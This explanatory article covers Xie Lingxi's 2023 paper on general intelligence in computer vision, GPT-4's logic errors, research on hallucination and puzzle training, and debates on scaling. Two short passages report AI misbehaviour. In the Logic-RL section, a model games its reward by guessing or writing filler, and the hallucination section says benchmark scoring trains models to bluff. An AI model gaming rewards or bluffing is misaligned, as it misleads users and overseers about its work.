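# Xie Lingxi on the limits of large language models and scaling

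## Who Xie Lingxi is and what Xie means by general intelligence

Xie Lingxi (谢凌曦), who publishes in English as Lingxi Xie, is a researcher in computer vision, the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with images and video. Three months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023) asked in *Towards AGI in Computer Vision* what their field could learn from it. GPT-4 is a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Such models improve in a fairly regular way as their makers add data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), and by 2023 many people wanted to know how far this scaling would go. Xie's group thought GPT-4 had made large progress towards general intelligence in language, but that vision could not follow until somebody built a world for the machine to practise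 in.

A search of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, found no posts by Xie, so the views described here come from that one paper and belong to all seven of its authors.

Most of Xie's other work is technical. As of late 2025, the entry *Lingxi Xie* in dblp, a standard computer science bibliography, lists 54 journal articles and 107 conference papers. The CSAuthors database page *Lingxi Xie* lists at least 198 papers from 2012 to 2024, including preprints. Neither total is exact. For example, the dblp entry includes a 2024 preprint on predicting the activity of drug compounds that seems to be by someone else with the same name.

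Most of the papers on the list are about finding objects in images, dividing images into regions and rebuilding scenes in three dimensions. *Visual Recognition by Request* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) is typical. It starts from the fact that people can recognise what they see at any level of detail while existing algorithms cannot, and it breaks recognition into small tasks called requests. The two exceptions are a 2023 article in *Nature* on forecasting the world's weather with neural networks and a 2024 paper at a leading machine-learning conference on QA-LoRA, a method for adapting large language models using limited computing resources. Xie had therefore worked directly on language models by 2024, though as a sideline.

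The AGI paper lists seven authors, all employed by Huawei, the Chinese technology company. Four of them (Xie, Kaifeng Bi, Xiaotao Gu and Qi Tian) also wrote the weather article together. A fifth, Xiaopeng Zhang, has led the vision team for PanGu, Huawei Cloud's family of large models, since 2020, according to Zhang's personal page, *Xiaopeng Zhang (张晓鹏) Ph.D*. The page mentions uses in mining, railways and electricity. So the authors wrote as people who build large models, and their doubts are about what such models still lack, not whether they are worth building.

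The manuscript is dated 6 June 2023 and labelled "draft", and dblp lists it only as a preprint. It is part survey and part position paper. The authors held a few conversations with GPT-4, reviewed about 160 publications and sketched a research programme that they call imaginary, but they ran no controlled experiments. Before their closing advice on research directions, they warn that the statements are personal opinions "and may be wrong".

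### The two training stages

Xie and colleagues describe one recipe for the chatbots of that year, among them ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the open model Vicuna. In the first stage, generative pre-training, a network works through a very large body of text and tries to predict each next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The network is nearly always a transformer, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. If the tokens of a text are $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the network gives a probability to every candidate for the next one, and training adjusts its parameters so as to shrink the loss

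$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

If the network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 in the sentence "The capital of France is Paris," that token adds about 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9, it adds only about 0.11. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the answers. Researchers call this self-supervised learning, and it is why the first stage can use so much data.

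After pre-training alone, a network continues text rather than following instructions. Given a question, it may answer or produce more questions, since both follow questions in ordinary documents. To correct this, the second stage, instruct fine-tuning, trains the same network further on instructions that people have paired with good answers. Where necessary, the developers also collect human judgements of the model's replies and apply reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when they earn a higher score. Xie and colleagues say this last step is meant to improve performance and reduce the need for data.

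They think the two stages do different jobs. Pre-training memorises the distribution of the text world, meaning which pieces of text tend to follow which others. Fine-tuning then ties these regularities to questions and answers so that a user can solve problems with them. They see a clear boundary between the stages because specific tasks drive fine-tuning but have no part in pre-training.

OpenAI confirmed this general recipe in its technical report on GPT-4 but did not disclose the model's size or the details of its data. Xie and colleagues write that they could not tell how GPT-4 had learned to handle images, especially text-heavy ones, such as a printed physics problem.

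### Intelligence as reward

Xie's group aims for artificial general intelligence (AGI). They begin with the usual verbal definition, that AGI is an algorithm that can do any intellectual task that people or other animals can, but they are not quite satisfied with it. Because it is based on living creatures, it leaves out the possibility that a machine could surpass them, perhaps by using more energy. Another definition in the literature is an algorithm that applies to as many tasks and situations as possible. The group objects that, without some further constraint, a large bundle of separate special-purpose programs would qualify.

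They do not rely on imitation of people either. A machine passes the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, if a human judge who exchanges text with it cannot tell it from a person. They think no system had seriously passed by mid-2023, because a judge who knew AI well could still pick out the chatbots quite easily. They draw the unusual conclusion that a useful AGI may not need to behave like a human at all.

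What they adopt instead comes from reinforcement learning, and they credit it to earlier work, including a 2021 article by David Silver and colleagues with the title "Reward is enough". An agent is a program that observes a situation, chooses an action and receives feedback. Its environment is the world, real or simulated, that responds to those actions. At each step $t$ the agent observes a state $s_t$ and picks an action $a_t$ from a set of $M$ possible actions. A reward function $r$ gives that choice a score, and a transition function determines the next state. The rule by which the agent chooses is its policy, $\pi$, so that $a_t = \pi(s_t)$. The goal of AGI is then to learn the policy with the highest expected total reward over an episode of $T$ steps:

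$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

The formula uses the expected total because the environment may involve chance, so the same policy can earn different totals on different runs. A single formula can cover so many tasks because states and actions can be of any kind. A state may be a paragraph, a photograph or a sound, and an action may be a sentence or the movement of an arm.

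Image classification, the task of naming what a photograph shows, is the simplest case. The state is one photograph, and the actions are the available labels. The reward is 1 for the right label and 0 for a wrong one. The episode ends after the program answers, so $T = 1$, the sum reduces to the single term $r(s_1, a_1)$, and its expected value is the program's accuracy. The transition function plays no role, because the next photograph is the same whether the program answers "cat" or "dog". A test on ten thousand photographs is therefore ten thousand one-step episodes. For this reason, Xie and colleagues call classification and related tasks, such as drawing a box around each object, weakened versions of the full problem. They think that a field that keeps pursuing higher scores on such tasks can drift away from AGI.

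The paper's example of how much a simple errand involves is the instruction "Buy me a cup of coffee". A robot that carries it out must at least explore without hurting anyone, recognise the coffee bar, talk to the shop assistant and grasp the cup. $T$ may be hundreds of steps, and each action changes what comes next. If the robot turns left, it sees a different street, and if it speaks unclearly, the assistant asks it to repeat the order. If the only reward is 1 when the coffee arrives, almost every action brings no immediate reward, so a good policy has to choose actions for what they make possible later.

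Small error rates also matter more in long episodes. A classifier that is right 99% of the time earns an expected reward of 0.99. But if an errand takes fifty steps, the robot has a 99% chance of getting each one right, and a single mistake makes the errand fail, the robot succeeds in only about 60% of attempts, since $0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$. Most real errands allow some mistakes, because a robot that takes a wrong turn can notice and go back, but a one-step test can't measure those skills.

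The formula makes the difference between the two cases more precise than the verbal definitions do, but it doesn't require generality. A chess program also maximises reward in an environment, and nobody would call it an AGI. Generality has to come from a separate requirement that one learned function cope with many kinds of state and action. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, whose 2007 article on universal intelligence is among the paper's references, handled this by adding up an agent's reward over all computable environments and giving simpler ones more weight. Xie and colleagues do not do this, and they set no threshold at which a system would count as AGI.

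The harder problem is where the reward comes from. It is obvious for a photograph with a known label, but hardly anyone could write it down for planning a life or comforting a friend. Xie and the co-authors partly concede this when they list the obstacles to AGI. Besides the complexity of real-world data and the lack of a theory of how human intelligence works, they mention that the link between human behaviour and its goal is sometimes obscure and hard to put into mathematics. If so, an engineer can use the definition to decide what to optimise only after someone has solved a good part of the problem.

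In a footnote, Xie and the co-authors limit AGI to problem-solving and deliberately leave out sentience and consciousness. Xie's argument therefore doesn't depend on whether a machine understands or feels anything in an inner sense, and the criticisms of GPT-4 are about what it can do.

### A spark in language, and vision far behind

By that standard GPT-4 did well. Xie and colleagues titled their chapter on it "Spark of AGI in NLP" (natural language processing, the field that works on text). They took the phrase from "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a paper by Microsoft researchers earlier in 2023. Their own trials used the 12 May version of GPT-4. It translated an English article into Chinese and picked out the names in it. It correctly added the non-prime numbers from 1 to 100, getting 3,990. It answered all the multiple-choice questions they show from the GRE, an American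 test for admission to graduate school. It also drafted a program that learns to play the video game *Space Invaders*, and filled in an empty function when the user pointed it out.

These are single conversations that the authors chose, so they show the model's range but not how often it succeeds. Two others in the set contain plain mistakes. Still, the range impressed the authors. Translation, name-finding and question answering had each been a research area with its own systems, but now one model handled all of them, and the user only had to change the request.

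Computer vision had no equivalent in 2023. Researchers typically trained a network to classify images, kept most of it as a "backbone", and attached a separate "head" for each additional task, such as locating objects or marking out regions. A head that improved results on one task was generally useless for another, such as writing captions or generating pictures. The paper reviews five lines of work that tried to unify these tasks, and describes each as promising but incomplete.

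- Open-world recognition lets a program look for any concept that a user can name in words. Words are clumsy, however, when a scene holds twenty similar objects and the user means one of them.
- Segment Anything, a model that its developers trained on about 10 million images, divides a picture into regions on request. It leans heavily on colour, and may separate an arm from the body exactly where the sleeve ends.
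- Generalised visual encoding puts many tasks into one common format so that a single network can learn them all. The authors question how far this goes beyond the older practice of training on several tasks at once.
- In LLM-guided systems a language model plans the steps and calls on vision programs to carry them out. If the program that finds objects misses a small or half-hidden one, the final answer will be wrong however good the plan was.
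- Multimodal dialogue extends chat to images, and it inherits the clumsiness of words.

They explain the gap using the definition. A chatbot has an environment in the formula's sense because people respond to what it writes, whereas vision programs mostly learn from fixed collections of labelled pictures, which don't respond. They propose copying GPT's two stages and adding a new one before them. Engineers would first build large, realistic simulated worlds. An agent would then explore those worlds and learn to predict what it will see next, given its own actions. After that, it would learn from human instructions to carry out tasks. They expect the vision models in this scheme to need orders of magnitude more parameters than language models, and they give no date by which any of it might work.

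## Hallucination and faulty reasoning in GPT-4

GPT-4 made mistakes in two of the conversations that Xie and colleagues printed, one about a logic puzzle and the other a game about a seven-digit number. Neither task looks harder than some of the tasks GPT-4 got right. For example, it correctly added up the non-primes from 1 to 100, which means subtracting the sum of the 25 primes, 1,060, from the total of 5,050. Missing a single prime would have made the answer wrong.

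### A knight, a knave and a spy

The puzzle has three people, Alex, Ben and Cody. One is a knight, who always tells the truth, one is a knave, who always lies, and one is a spy, who may do either. Alex says that Cody is the knave. Ben says that Alex is the knight. Cody says, "I am the spy." The task is to work out who is who.

There are only six ways to hand out the roles, so it's easy to try them all.

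| Alex | Ben | Cody | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| knight | spy | knave | Yes |
| knight | knave | spy | No: Alex, a knight, would be lying about Cody |
| knave | knight | spy | No: Ben, a knight, would be lying about Alex |
| spy | knight | knave | No: Ben, a knight, would be lying about Alex |
| knave | spy | knight | No: Cody, a knight, would be lying about being the spy |
| spy | knave | knight | No: Cody, a knight, would be lying about being the spy |

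GPT-4 answered that Alex was the knave, Ben the knight and Cody the spy. Xie's group comments that the reasoning "seems fine", which is too generous. GPT-4's first mistake is its claim that a knave cannot say "I am the spy", when a knave can say this because it is a lie.

With that option ruled out, sound logic leads to the wrong answer. A knight can't say "I am the spy" either, so Cody would have to be the spy. Alex's statement about Cody would then be false, which would make Alex the knave and Ben the knight. But Ben said Alex was a knight, which would be a lie, and knights never lie. GPT-4 could have caught the mistake by checking its answer against Ben's statement.

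### The seven-digit game

In the game, GPT-4 had to ask for the digits of a seven-digit number one at a time, without asking for two neighbouring digits in a row. It asked for the fourth digit, then the second, fifth, first, third, sixth and seventh. The sixth and seventh are neighbours, so the last question broke the rule.

GPT-4 made the decisive mistake earlier, when it asked for the third digit immediately after the first. That question was legal, but it lost the game. The third, sixth and seventh digits were still left, and the only way to keep the sixth and seventh apart was to ask for the third between them, in the order 6, 3, 7 or 7, 3, 6.

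It is unclear whether GPT-4 misunderstood the rule or failed to plan. The first six questions suggest that it failed to plan. Someone who asked for the digits in a random order would get through six questions without breaking the rule only about 17% of the time (860 of the 5,040 possible orders), so GPT-4 was probably taking the rule into account. The last question is some evidence that it misunderstood the rule, because it asked for the seventh digit when it could have said that no legal question remained. One game isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but thirty games with different rules might have been, especially if the experimenters had also asked GPT-4 to write out a full order before starting.

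Xie and colleagues conclude from these trials that large language models cannot guarantee complex logic and may hallucinate, that is, produce fluent output that is false or contradicts itself or its source. Their evidence is enough to support the first claim for the 12 May version of GPT-4, since one wrong answer shows that right answers are not guaranteed. The trials don't show how often GPT-4 failed at such puzzles, whether it would have failed again on a second try, or whether other language models share the weakness.

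That summer, *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (Arkoudas, 2023) made a much stronger claim than Xie's group had. Arkoudas gave the model 21 reasoning problems of different kinds and analysed its answers in detail. The paper acknowledges that GPT-4 was a very substantial improvement on its predecessor. A handful of failures can't establish that the model is unable to reason, because a model that fails one puzzle may solve the next.

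### Why models make things up

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues gave the best account of the causes two years later, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

They use an existing distinction between two kinds of hallucination. An extrinsic hallucination, such as a wrong birthday, contradicts the training data or the outside world. An intrinsic one contradicts the user's prompt. GPT-4's answer to the puzzle fits the intrinsic kind, since the question contained everything needed to refute it.

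Their explanation starts with pre-training. Suppose someone mixes valid statements with an equal number of random false ones and asks a program to sort them. Any language model can do this job: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's rate of errors when it writes text depends on how badly it sorts:

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot \text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

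Here $|V|$ is the number of valid statements and $|E|$ the number of plausible false ones. For birthdays the fraction is tiny, because 364 dates are wrong for each person. The last term, $\delta$, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those of the real text at the threshold. Ordinary pre-training pushes $\delta$ towards zero, since otherwise a simple rescaling of the probabilities would reduce the loss. If both terms are negligible and the model sorts 10% of the statements wrongly, at least 20% of what it writes will be false.

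A network can learn facts that follow a pattern, such as spelling, but facts like birthdays have no pattern, so the model has to have seen each one. According to the theory, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pre-training should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the share of things seen only once so far.

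All this holds even if the training text contains no errors, and it doesn't depend on the network predicting one word at a time. That supports Xie's suspicion of models that learn the distribution of text, and gives it a firmer basis than two bad conversations. But Kalai's group rejects the stronger view that hallucination is inevitable. A program that used a database of questions and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate. They argue that errors are unavoidable only for base models, which have had only pre-training.

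Kalai's group argues that finished chatbots still make things up because of how they are tested. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure of a date scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting doubt, so developers who train for high scores also train models to bluff. The group proposes stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. At $t = 0.9$ a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure.

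This is awkward for a definition of intelligence as maximising reward. Under the scoring in Xie's simplest example, image classification, a good learner never says that it doesn't know.

Later models hallucinate less, though unevenly. Jiang Zhenhui (蒋镇辉), Lu Yi (鲁艺) and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong tested 37 Chinese and American models of the 2025 generation in *警惕 AI“信口开河”* (roughly, "Beware of AI talking off the top of its head"). OpenAI's GPT-5 took the top two places, in its thinking and automatic modes, followed by Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus models. Overall, the models were better at staying faithful to the material they were given than at getting facts right. The ranking is dated because both companies have since released stronger models.

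That unevenness is roughly what the theory predicts. A model can avoid contradicting its prompt by working more carefully, but care can't supply a birthday it never learned. In an example from Kalai's group, DeepSeek-V3 was asked to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a related model trained to reason at length before answering, spelled the word out letter by letter and found the single D.

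### Logic puzzles after GPT-4

GPT-4's failure on the spy puzzle looks like the same kind of error as miscounting letters, so training a model to work step by step ought to help. Tian Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested almost exactly this in *Logic-RL*. (Tian Xie, then an intern at Microsoft Research Asia, is not Xie Lingxi.) They used computer-generated puzzles with two to eight people, each a knight or a knave. These puzzles differ somewhat from the one GPT-4 got wrong because they have no spies, so every statement is either reliably true or reliably false.

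They trained Qwen2.5, a small open model with 7 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on fewer than 5,000 puzzles. The model had to write out its reasoning and then its answer. It gained 1 point for the right format and lost 1 for the wrong one. It also gained 2 points for a correct solution, lost 1.5 for a wrong one, and lost 2 for a missing or unreadable one. Nobody graded the reasoning line by line. The share of puzzles solved changed as follows.

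| Model | 2 people | 3 people | 5 people | 8 people | Average, 2 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind guessing | 25% | 12.5% | 3% | 0.4% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 57% | 32% | 11% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 49% | 40% | 11% | 1% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training | 99% | 99% | 92% | 67% | 89% |
| o3-mini-high | 99% | 98% | 95% | 83% | 94% |

GPT-4o, a successor of GPT-4, solved 57% of the three-person puzzles. If GPT-4 was about as good at the spy puzzle, Xie's group was nearly as likely to see it fail as succeed. The table also shows how quickly accuracy fell as the number of people increased, which a single conversation could not show.

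The training results are evidence against the idea that language models can't do this sort of logic. The model trained on puzzles with three to seven people, and its accuracy on puzzles with eight rose from 1% to 67%. To check for memorisation, Tian Xie and colleagues changed one person's statement or reordered the statements, then counted how many previously solved puzzles the model now got wrong. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on new puzzles with little or no increase in this measure, while fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers raised accuracy slightly and greatly increased memorisation. The puzzle training also improved the model's results on problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, by 125% in relative terms.

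Under the early scoring rules, the model learned to collect reward without reasoning, for example by guessing repeatedly or writing filler in place of reasoning, and the researchers had to keep tightening the rules. Reasoning models did not all do well, with OpenAI's o1 averaging only 42%. The scoring also penalizes a missing answer more than a wrong one, a flaw that Kalai's group describes. This is harmless for puzzles that always have a solution, but it would be a bad lesson for a model that people also ask about facts it may not know, such as birthdays.

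Such puzzles have since become commonly used to train models. *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (2025), for example, uses the same collection to train models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. A high score on them is now weaker evidence of how a model handles an unfamiliar problem than it would have been for GPT-4.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics competitions are a better test of how models handle unfamiliar problems, because the organisers set new ones each year. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which combines a language model with reinforcement learning, solved three of the six problems in the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. People first translated the problems into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step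 of a proof, and AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean. In 2025 a version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose language model, solved five of the six new problems in ordinary English, and human graders marked its proofs.

Lean would have rejected any AlphaProof proof with a step as bad as "a knave cannot say 'I am the spy'". So systems built on language models can carry out long chains of correct reasoning on problems that are new to them, and the claim that language models cannot reason deeply is wrong. Many people who read GPT-4's mistakes made that claim, though Xie and the co-authors never quite did.

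Their claim that a language model cannot guarantee a right answer is stronger. A successful proof shows what a model can do at its best, but not how many attempts failed first. The guarantee comes from Lean, which would check a careless student's proof in the same way. A developer could have caught GPT-4's mistake on the spy puzzle much more easily, with a short program that tries the six assignments and rejects any answer that doesn't fit the puzzle's conditions.

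How much the missing guarantee matters therefore depends on the task. If a program can check the answer, an unreliable model can be part of a reliable system, though some attempts will be wasted. Someone who asks for a summary of a court case or the birthday of a little-known researcher usually has no such program, and has to look up the answer or trust the model.

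## Learning from text, learning from a world, and whether scale is enough

When a model submits a proof to Lean, Lean accepts or rejects it, and the model can learn from the result. Xie and colleagues think that general intelligence comes from this kind of exchange. Their central argument has four steps.

1. A system gains general intelligence by acting in an environment and learning from what happens.
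2. Chat gave language models an environment.
3. Computer vision has no such environment, so researchers train programs on fixed sets of pictures.
4. Vision therefore needs a new way of learning, inside simulated worlds.

The opening claim goes further than the group's definition of AGI as maximising reward. Under that definition, an AGI must do well in an environment, but it could have learned elsewhere, for instance from records of what other agents did. Xie's group appeals to three pioneers to support the stronger claim. In the 1970s David Marr wanted vision programs to build a model of the world and learn by interacting with it, and the roboticists Hans Moravec and Rodney Brooks also stressed learning from environments. These are respectable opinions rather than experimental evidence, so the argument depends mostly on the example of GPT.

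### Is chat an environment?

The group interprets the user's prompt as the state, the model's answer as the action and the user's feedback as the reward. They call chat the perfect task for an agent in a world of pure text, because the agent talks to people and gets responses, and because a user can put any task into the form of a chat. They consider this the most important insight of GPT, and think the two training stages follow from it.

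This is a good description of a chatbot in use. If someone asks for a cake recipe and then complains that it contains nuts, the second message depends on the first answer. But the description fits pre-training poorly. Suppose a network gives most of its probability to "Lyon" after the words "The capital of France is". The next word in the training text is still "Paris". A wrong prediction raises the loss, but it never changes the text the network receives next. When explaining how their proposal differs from GPT, Xie's group acknowledges that the text stays the same whatever the model does.

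Fine-tuning on answers that people have written works the same way. Reinforcement learning from human judgements is different, but in its early form the interaction was very short. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described their set-up in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which Xie's group cites. The model received a prompt and wrote a reply, a second network that predicted human preferences scored it, and the episode ended. If the reply counts as one action, the episode has length one, as in image classification.

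GPT-4 probably owed most of its ability to a very large sample of text and little to acting in an environment. If language models trained almost entirely without an environment, the lack of one can't be the whole reason that vision models fell behind.

The data may be a large part of the reason. Bai, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Modeling Enables Scalable Learning for Large Vision Models*, point out that Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, holds 250 billion pages. Many of these contain ready-made demonstrations of tasks, such as translations and answered questions. Vision researchers have no dataset of similar size and variety. The people who wrote the web pages had also often acted in the world and were reporting what they found, whereas a photograph of a kitchen seldom comes with a record of what anyone did there next.

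### What text leaves out

Xie and colleagues give several reasons why language isn't enough. The first is that about 85% of what people learn comes through sight. They call this figure common knowledge and cite no source. It's hard to see how anyone would measure it, since a student who learns about volcanoes from a book is using both sight and language.

They also argue that vision includes language, because people read by recognising characters in an image. A complete vision system would therefore need every ability of a complete language system. This is a fair description of the goal, but it gives little guidance on how best to reach it. Children learn to talk before they can read, and blind people learn language without seeing a page.

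Their practical examples are better. Someone who wants to identify an unfamiliar animal does best to photograph it and search with the picture, since a description in words will be vague or wrong. A user can mark a person in a crowded scene with a single point, which is much easier than typing out the colour of their jacket, the car behind them and whom they are talking to. These examples show that words are a clumsy way to pick things out, but not that a model trained on words lacks knowledge of things like jackets and cars.

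In *ChatGPT 等语言大模型到底做对了什么？* (2025) (roughly, "What did ChatGPT and other large language models actually get right?"), Yuan Yulin (袁毓林), a linguist at the University of Macau, argues that such a model can have much of this knowledge. Yuan took the first 500 sentences containing the word for "table" in a Chinese text corpus and picked out 33. From these alone, a reader can learn that tables may be wood, stone or iron, that they have legs and sometimes drawers, that people eat, write and play mahjong at them, and that cooks hide under them during a robbery. A reader can also learn that people get a bump if they hit their head on a table, and that a vase may fall and break if somebody knocks the table it is on. Yuan expects that thousands of such sentences would cover nearly everything people know about tables.

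Yuan does the same for "hungry". A language model has no stomach, but it can learn from text that hunger makes stomachs rumble and bodies tremble, that food stops hunger, and that hunger can kill. Yuan compares the model to a person blind from birth who has learned from friends that grass is green.

This argument has a gap, because Yuan chose the sentences as a reader who already knew what a table was. They show that the information is in the text, not that a network extracts it or can use it. Yuan mentions a test of this, in which Wang and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to predict how a text-based virtual environment would change after an action. On common-sense tasks such as boiling water, it was right about 60% of the time. One could call that a partial model of the world, as someone did in the online discussion Yuan describes, but it is a poor basis for planning. If the errors are independent,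 a five-step prediction would be right at every step only about 8% of the time.

Yuan also concedes that text gives an approximate and sometimes distorted picture of the world, like the shadows in Plato's cave, and that much human knowledge isn't verbal, so training on video and other media matters. Yuan still thinks language models can lead to AGI. Yuan therefore disagrees with Xie's group more about whether a model must also act than about whether text is complete.

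### Sampling the world or simulating it

An agent that learns by acting needs an environment to act in. Training in the real world is expensive and can be dangerous, so researchers have mostly limited it to small experiments, such as teaching robot arms to grasp objects. Simulation is cheaper, but simulated rooms don't look quite real and simulated people don't behave like real ones, so an agent that does well in simulation may do badly in the real world.

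Xie and colleagues say that, because of these difficulties, the field has sampled the world instead. Researchers collect pictures or videos, guess what an agent would need to know about them and have people label them accordingly. The pictures cover a tiny part of the world, and the labels record only what somebody thought to ask for. A label can identify an object as a chair and mark its edges, but it usually doesn't record whether the chair would slide if someone pushed it. An agent in a good simulated room could find out by pushing it.

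Their proposal starts with building such rooms, which they want to be plentiful, realistic and open to many kinds of interaction. They discuss two existing systems. Habitat offers more than 200 scenes scanned from real places. ProcTHOR arranges objects from a three-dimensional library into random rooms, so it can produce as many as anyone wants. Scanned scenes tend to look better, but generated ones are more plentiful, and the group thinks every existing method involves some version of this trade-off.

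Next, the agent explores and learns to predict what it will see. The paper gives no formula for this, but the natural one resembles the loss for text:

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p(s_{t+1} \mid s_1, a_1, \dots, s_t, a_t).$$

Here $s_t$ is the frame the agent sees at step $t$, and $a_t$ is the action it takes, which is the new part. If an agent facing a closed cupboard opens the door, the next frame may show plates. If it turns left, the next frame shows a wall. To predict both, the network has to learn something about cupboards and the effects of the agent's movements. An ordinary video would show only one of these outcomes, without identifying what caused it. The group thinks this training would be especially useful while environments are scarce, presumably because one room can produce many different sequences.

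There are at least two problems. One is that most of a frame is the same as the one before it, so a network can get a fairly low loss by copying the previous frame. Xie's group recognises this redundancy and expects compression to be central to the design of the task. The other is how the agent chooses its actions. If it chose them only to make prediction easy, it could face a blank wall forever. The group says that new training tasks must allow efficient exploration, but doesn't say how.

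Finally, people give the agent instructions. Xie and colleagues suggest starting with simple tasks, such as exploring and fetching, and combining these into longer ones. They guess that this stage could need orders of magnitude more instruction data than chatbots did. Ordinary recognition should then take little extra work. For example, a robot that can fetch coffee has to keep track of the people around it, so with the right prompt it should be able to report where they are.

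A post from a vision laboratory at Brown University (2026) gives reasons to doubt this last part. It responds to a different text, which treated action as the whole purpose of computer vision, but the objection applies here too. Engineers use vision to measure objects precisely, artists use it to make scenes for virtual reality, and scientists use it to code animal behaviour. None of them needs a program that acts, and the post argues that the field shouldn't make action a compulsory part of pre-training. Xie's group could reply that a measuring tool isn't an AGI. But they also expect an agent to learn conventional vision tasks by training on errands, and an agent can fetch coffee many times without learning to measure a machine part to a hundredth of a millimetre.

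### Whether scale is enough

Xie and colleagues still favor large models. They want vision models to have orders of magnitude more parameters than language models, on the grounds that vision includes language, though that reasoning only supports making them at least as large. They doubt the value of making models larger while the environments stay poor. They say performance can level off quickly as researchers draw more rooms from ProcTHOR, both on tasks that involve acting and on recognition. They see this as a major obstacle to vision models showing a scaling law, the regular fall in error with size, data and computing power that language models show.

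It is easy to see why this might happen. Suppose an agent trains in $n$ generated rooms and then works in real ones, and its error is

$$E(n) = E_{\text{gap}} + c\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

The second term shrinks as the agent sees more rooms. The first comes from the difference between generated rooms and real ones, and more rooms from the same generator don't reduce it. For illustration, suppose $E_{\text{gap}}$ is 20%, and the other term is 40% at 100 rooms and halves with every tenfold increase. The error is then 60% with 100 rooms, 40% with 1,000, 30% with 10,000 and 25% with 100,000. Each step takes ten times as many rooms and reduces the error by half as much as the step before. The error never falls below 20%, and a larger network wouldn't change that.

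But the group gives no figures for the levelling-off, so it's unclear how early it comes. The generated rooms were useful up to that point. Matt Deitke and colleagues, who built ProcTHOR in 2022, trained a simple model in 10,000 generated houses and got the best results at the time on six benchmarks for navigating and moving objects.

Bai and colleagues offer evidence that vision models can scale without any environment. They trained on 1.64 billion images and video frames, with no text. One network turned each image into 256 tokens from a vocabulary of 8,192, which gave about 420 billion tokens in total. A second network, nearly identical in design to a language model, learned to predict the next token. The researchers put labels into the same format by drawing them as pictures, such as a coloured box around an object.

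They trained models with 300 million, 600 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, and the larger models learned faster. To test whether this carried over to tasks, they showed each model five examples of a task, such as a photograph followed by its depth map, and then a new photograph. The larger models gave the correct map a higher probability, and the same held for marking regions, finding edges and estimating the angles of surfaces. Removing any one kind of training data made the results worse.

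This is limited evidence against the view that vision models can't scale on sampled data. The sizes tested span only a factor of ten, and the models still did worse than specialised ones. The reference answers for the four tasks came from other methods, not from human labels or measurements, and the experiment didn't require any model to act.

Opinion in China has been divided on the wider question. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) found that many senior Chinese scientists thought it unwise to rely on large generative models as the only path to AGI. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), is more optimistic. In an interview translated by Geopolitechs (*BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*), he says next-token prediction leads towards AGI and should work for images, video and data that combine vision, language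 and action.

Huang's academy has built Emu3 on this principle. The model converts text, images and video into tokens and predicts the next token with a single architecture, as Jin Haotian (晋浩天) reported on the Chinese news site Huanqiu when the work appeared in *Nature*. *Vision as Unified Multimodal Generation* (2026) describes SenseNova-Vision, which treats many older vision tasks as generating text, images or both. It marks out regions and estimates three-dimensional shape without a separate "head" for each task.

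These systems make the final step of Xie's argument harder to defend as it stands. In 2023 the group presented the lack of an environment as the essential reason why vision had no unified system. Since then developers have unified many vision tasks by changing the format of the data. This leaves the group's narrower claim that a system must practise in an environment to be able to carry out long tasks in the physical world.

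### Later evidence

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, defended a similar claim in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argued that learning from human data was nearing its limits in fields such as mathematics and coding, and that future agents would learn mainly from their own experience. They also criticised rewards based on a person's opinion of an answer before anyone has tried it out, which is like judging a cake by its recipe without tasting it. This criticism applies to chat as an environment, at least in the form that early chatbots used.

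Silver and Sutton's essay isn't independent support for Xie's group, because they also co-wrote the article from which the group took its definition of AGI. But the essay includes a concrete example, AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then produced about 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

Software gives language models a fuller environment than early chat training did. An agent sees files and error messages, edits a file or runs a command, and earns a reward if the program passes its tests. Each edit changes what the agent sees next, and an episode can run to hundreds of steps. Developers now commonly train models this way. This supports the idea that acting and getting feedback improves a model, but these models had already learned from huge amounts of human text, as had the small model that improved so much on knight-and-knave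 puzzles. The evidence so far favours learning from text first and then from acting, but it is little help in judging whether an agent could skip the text.

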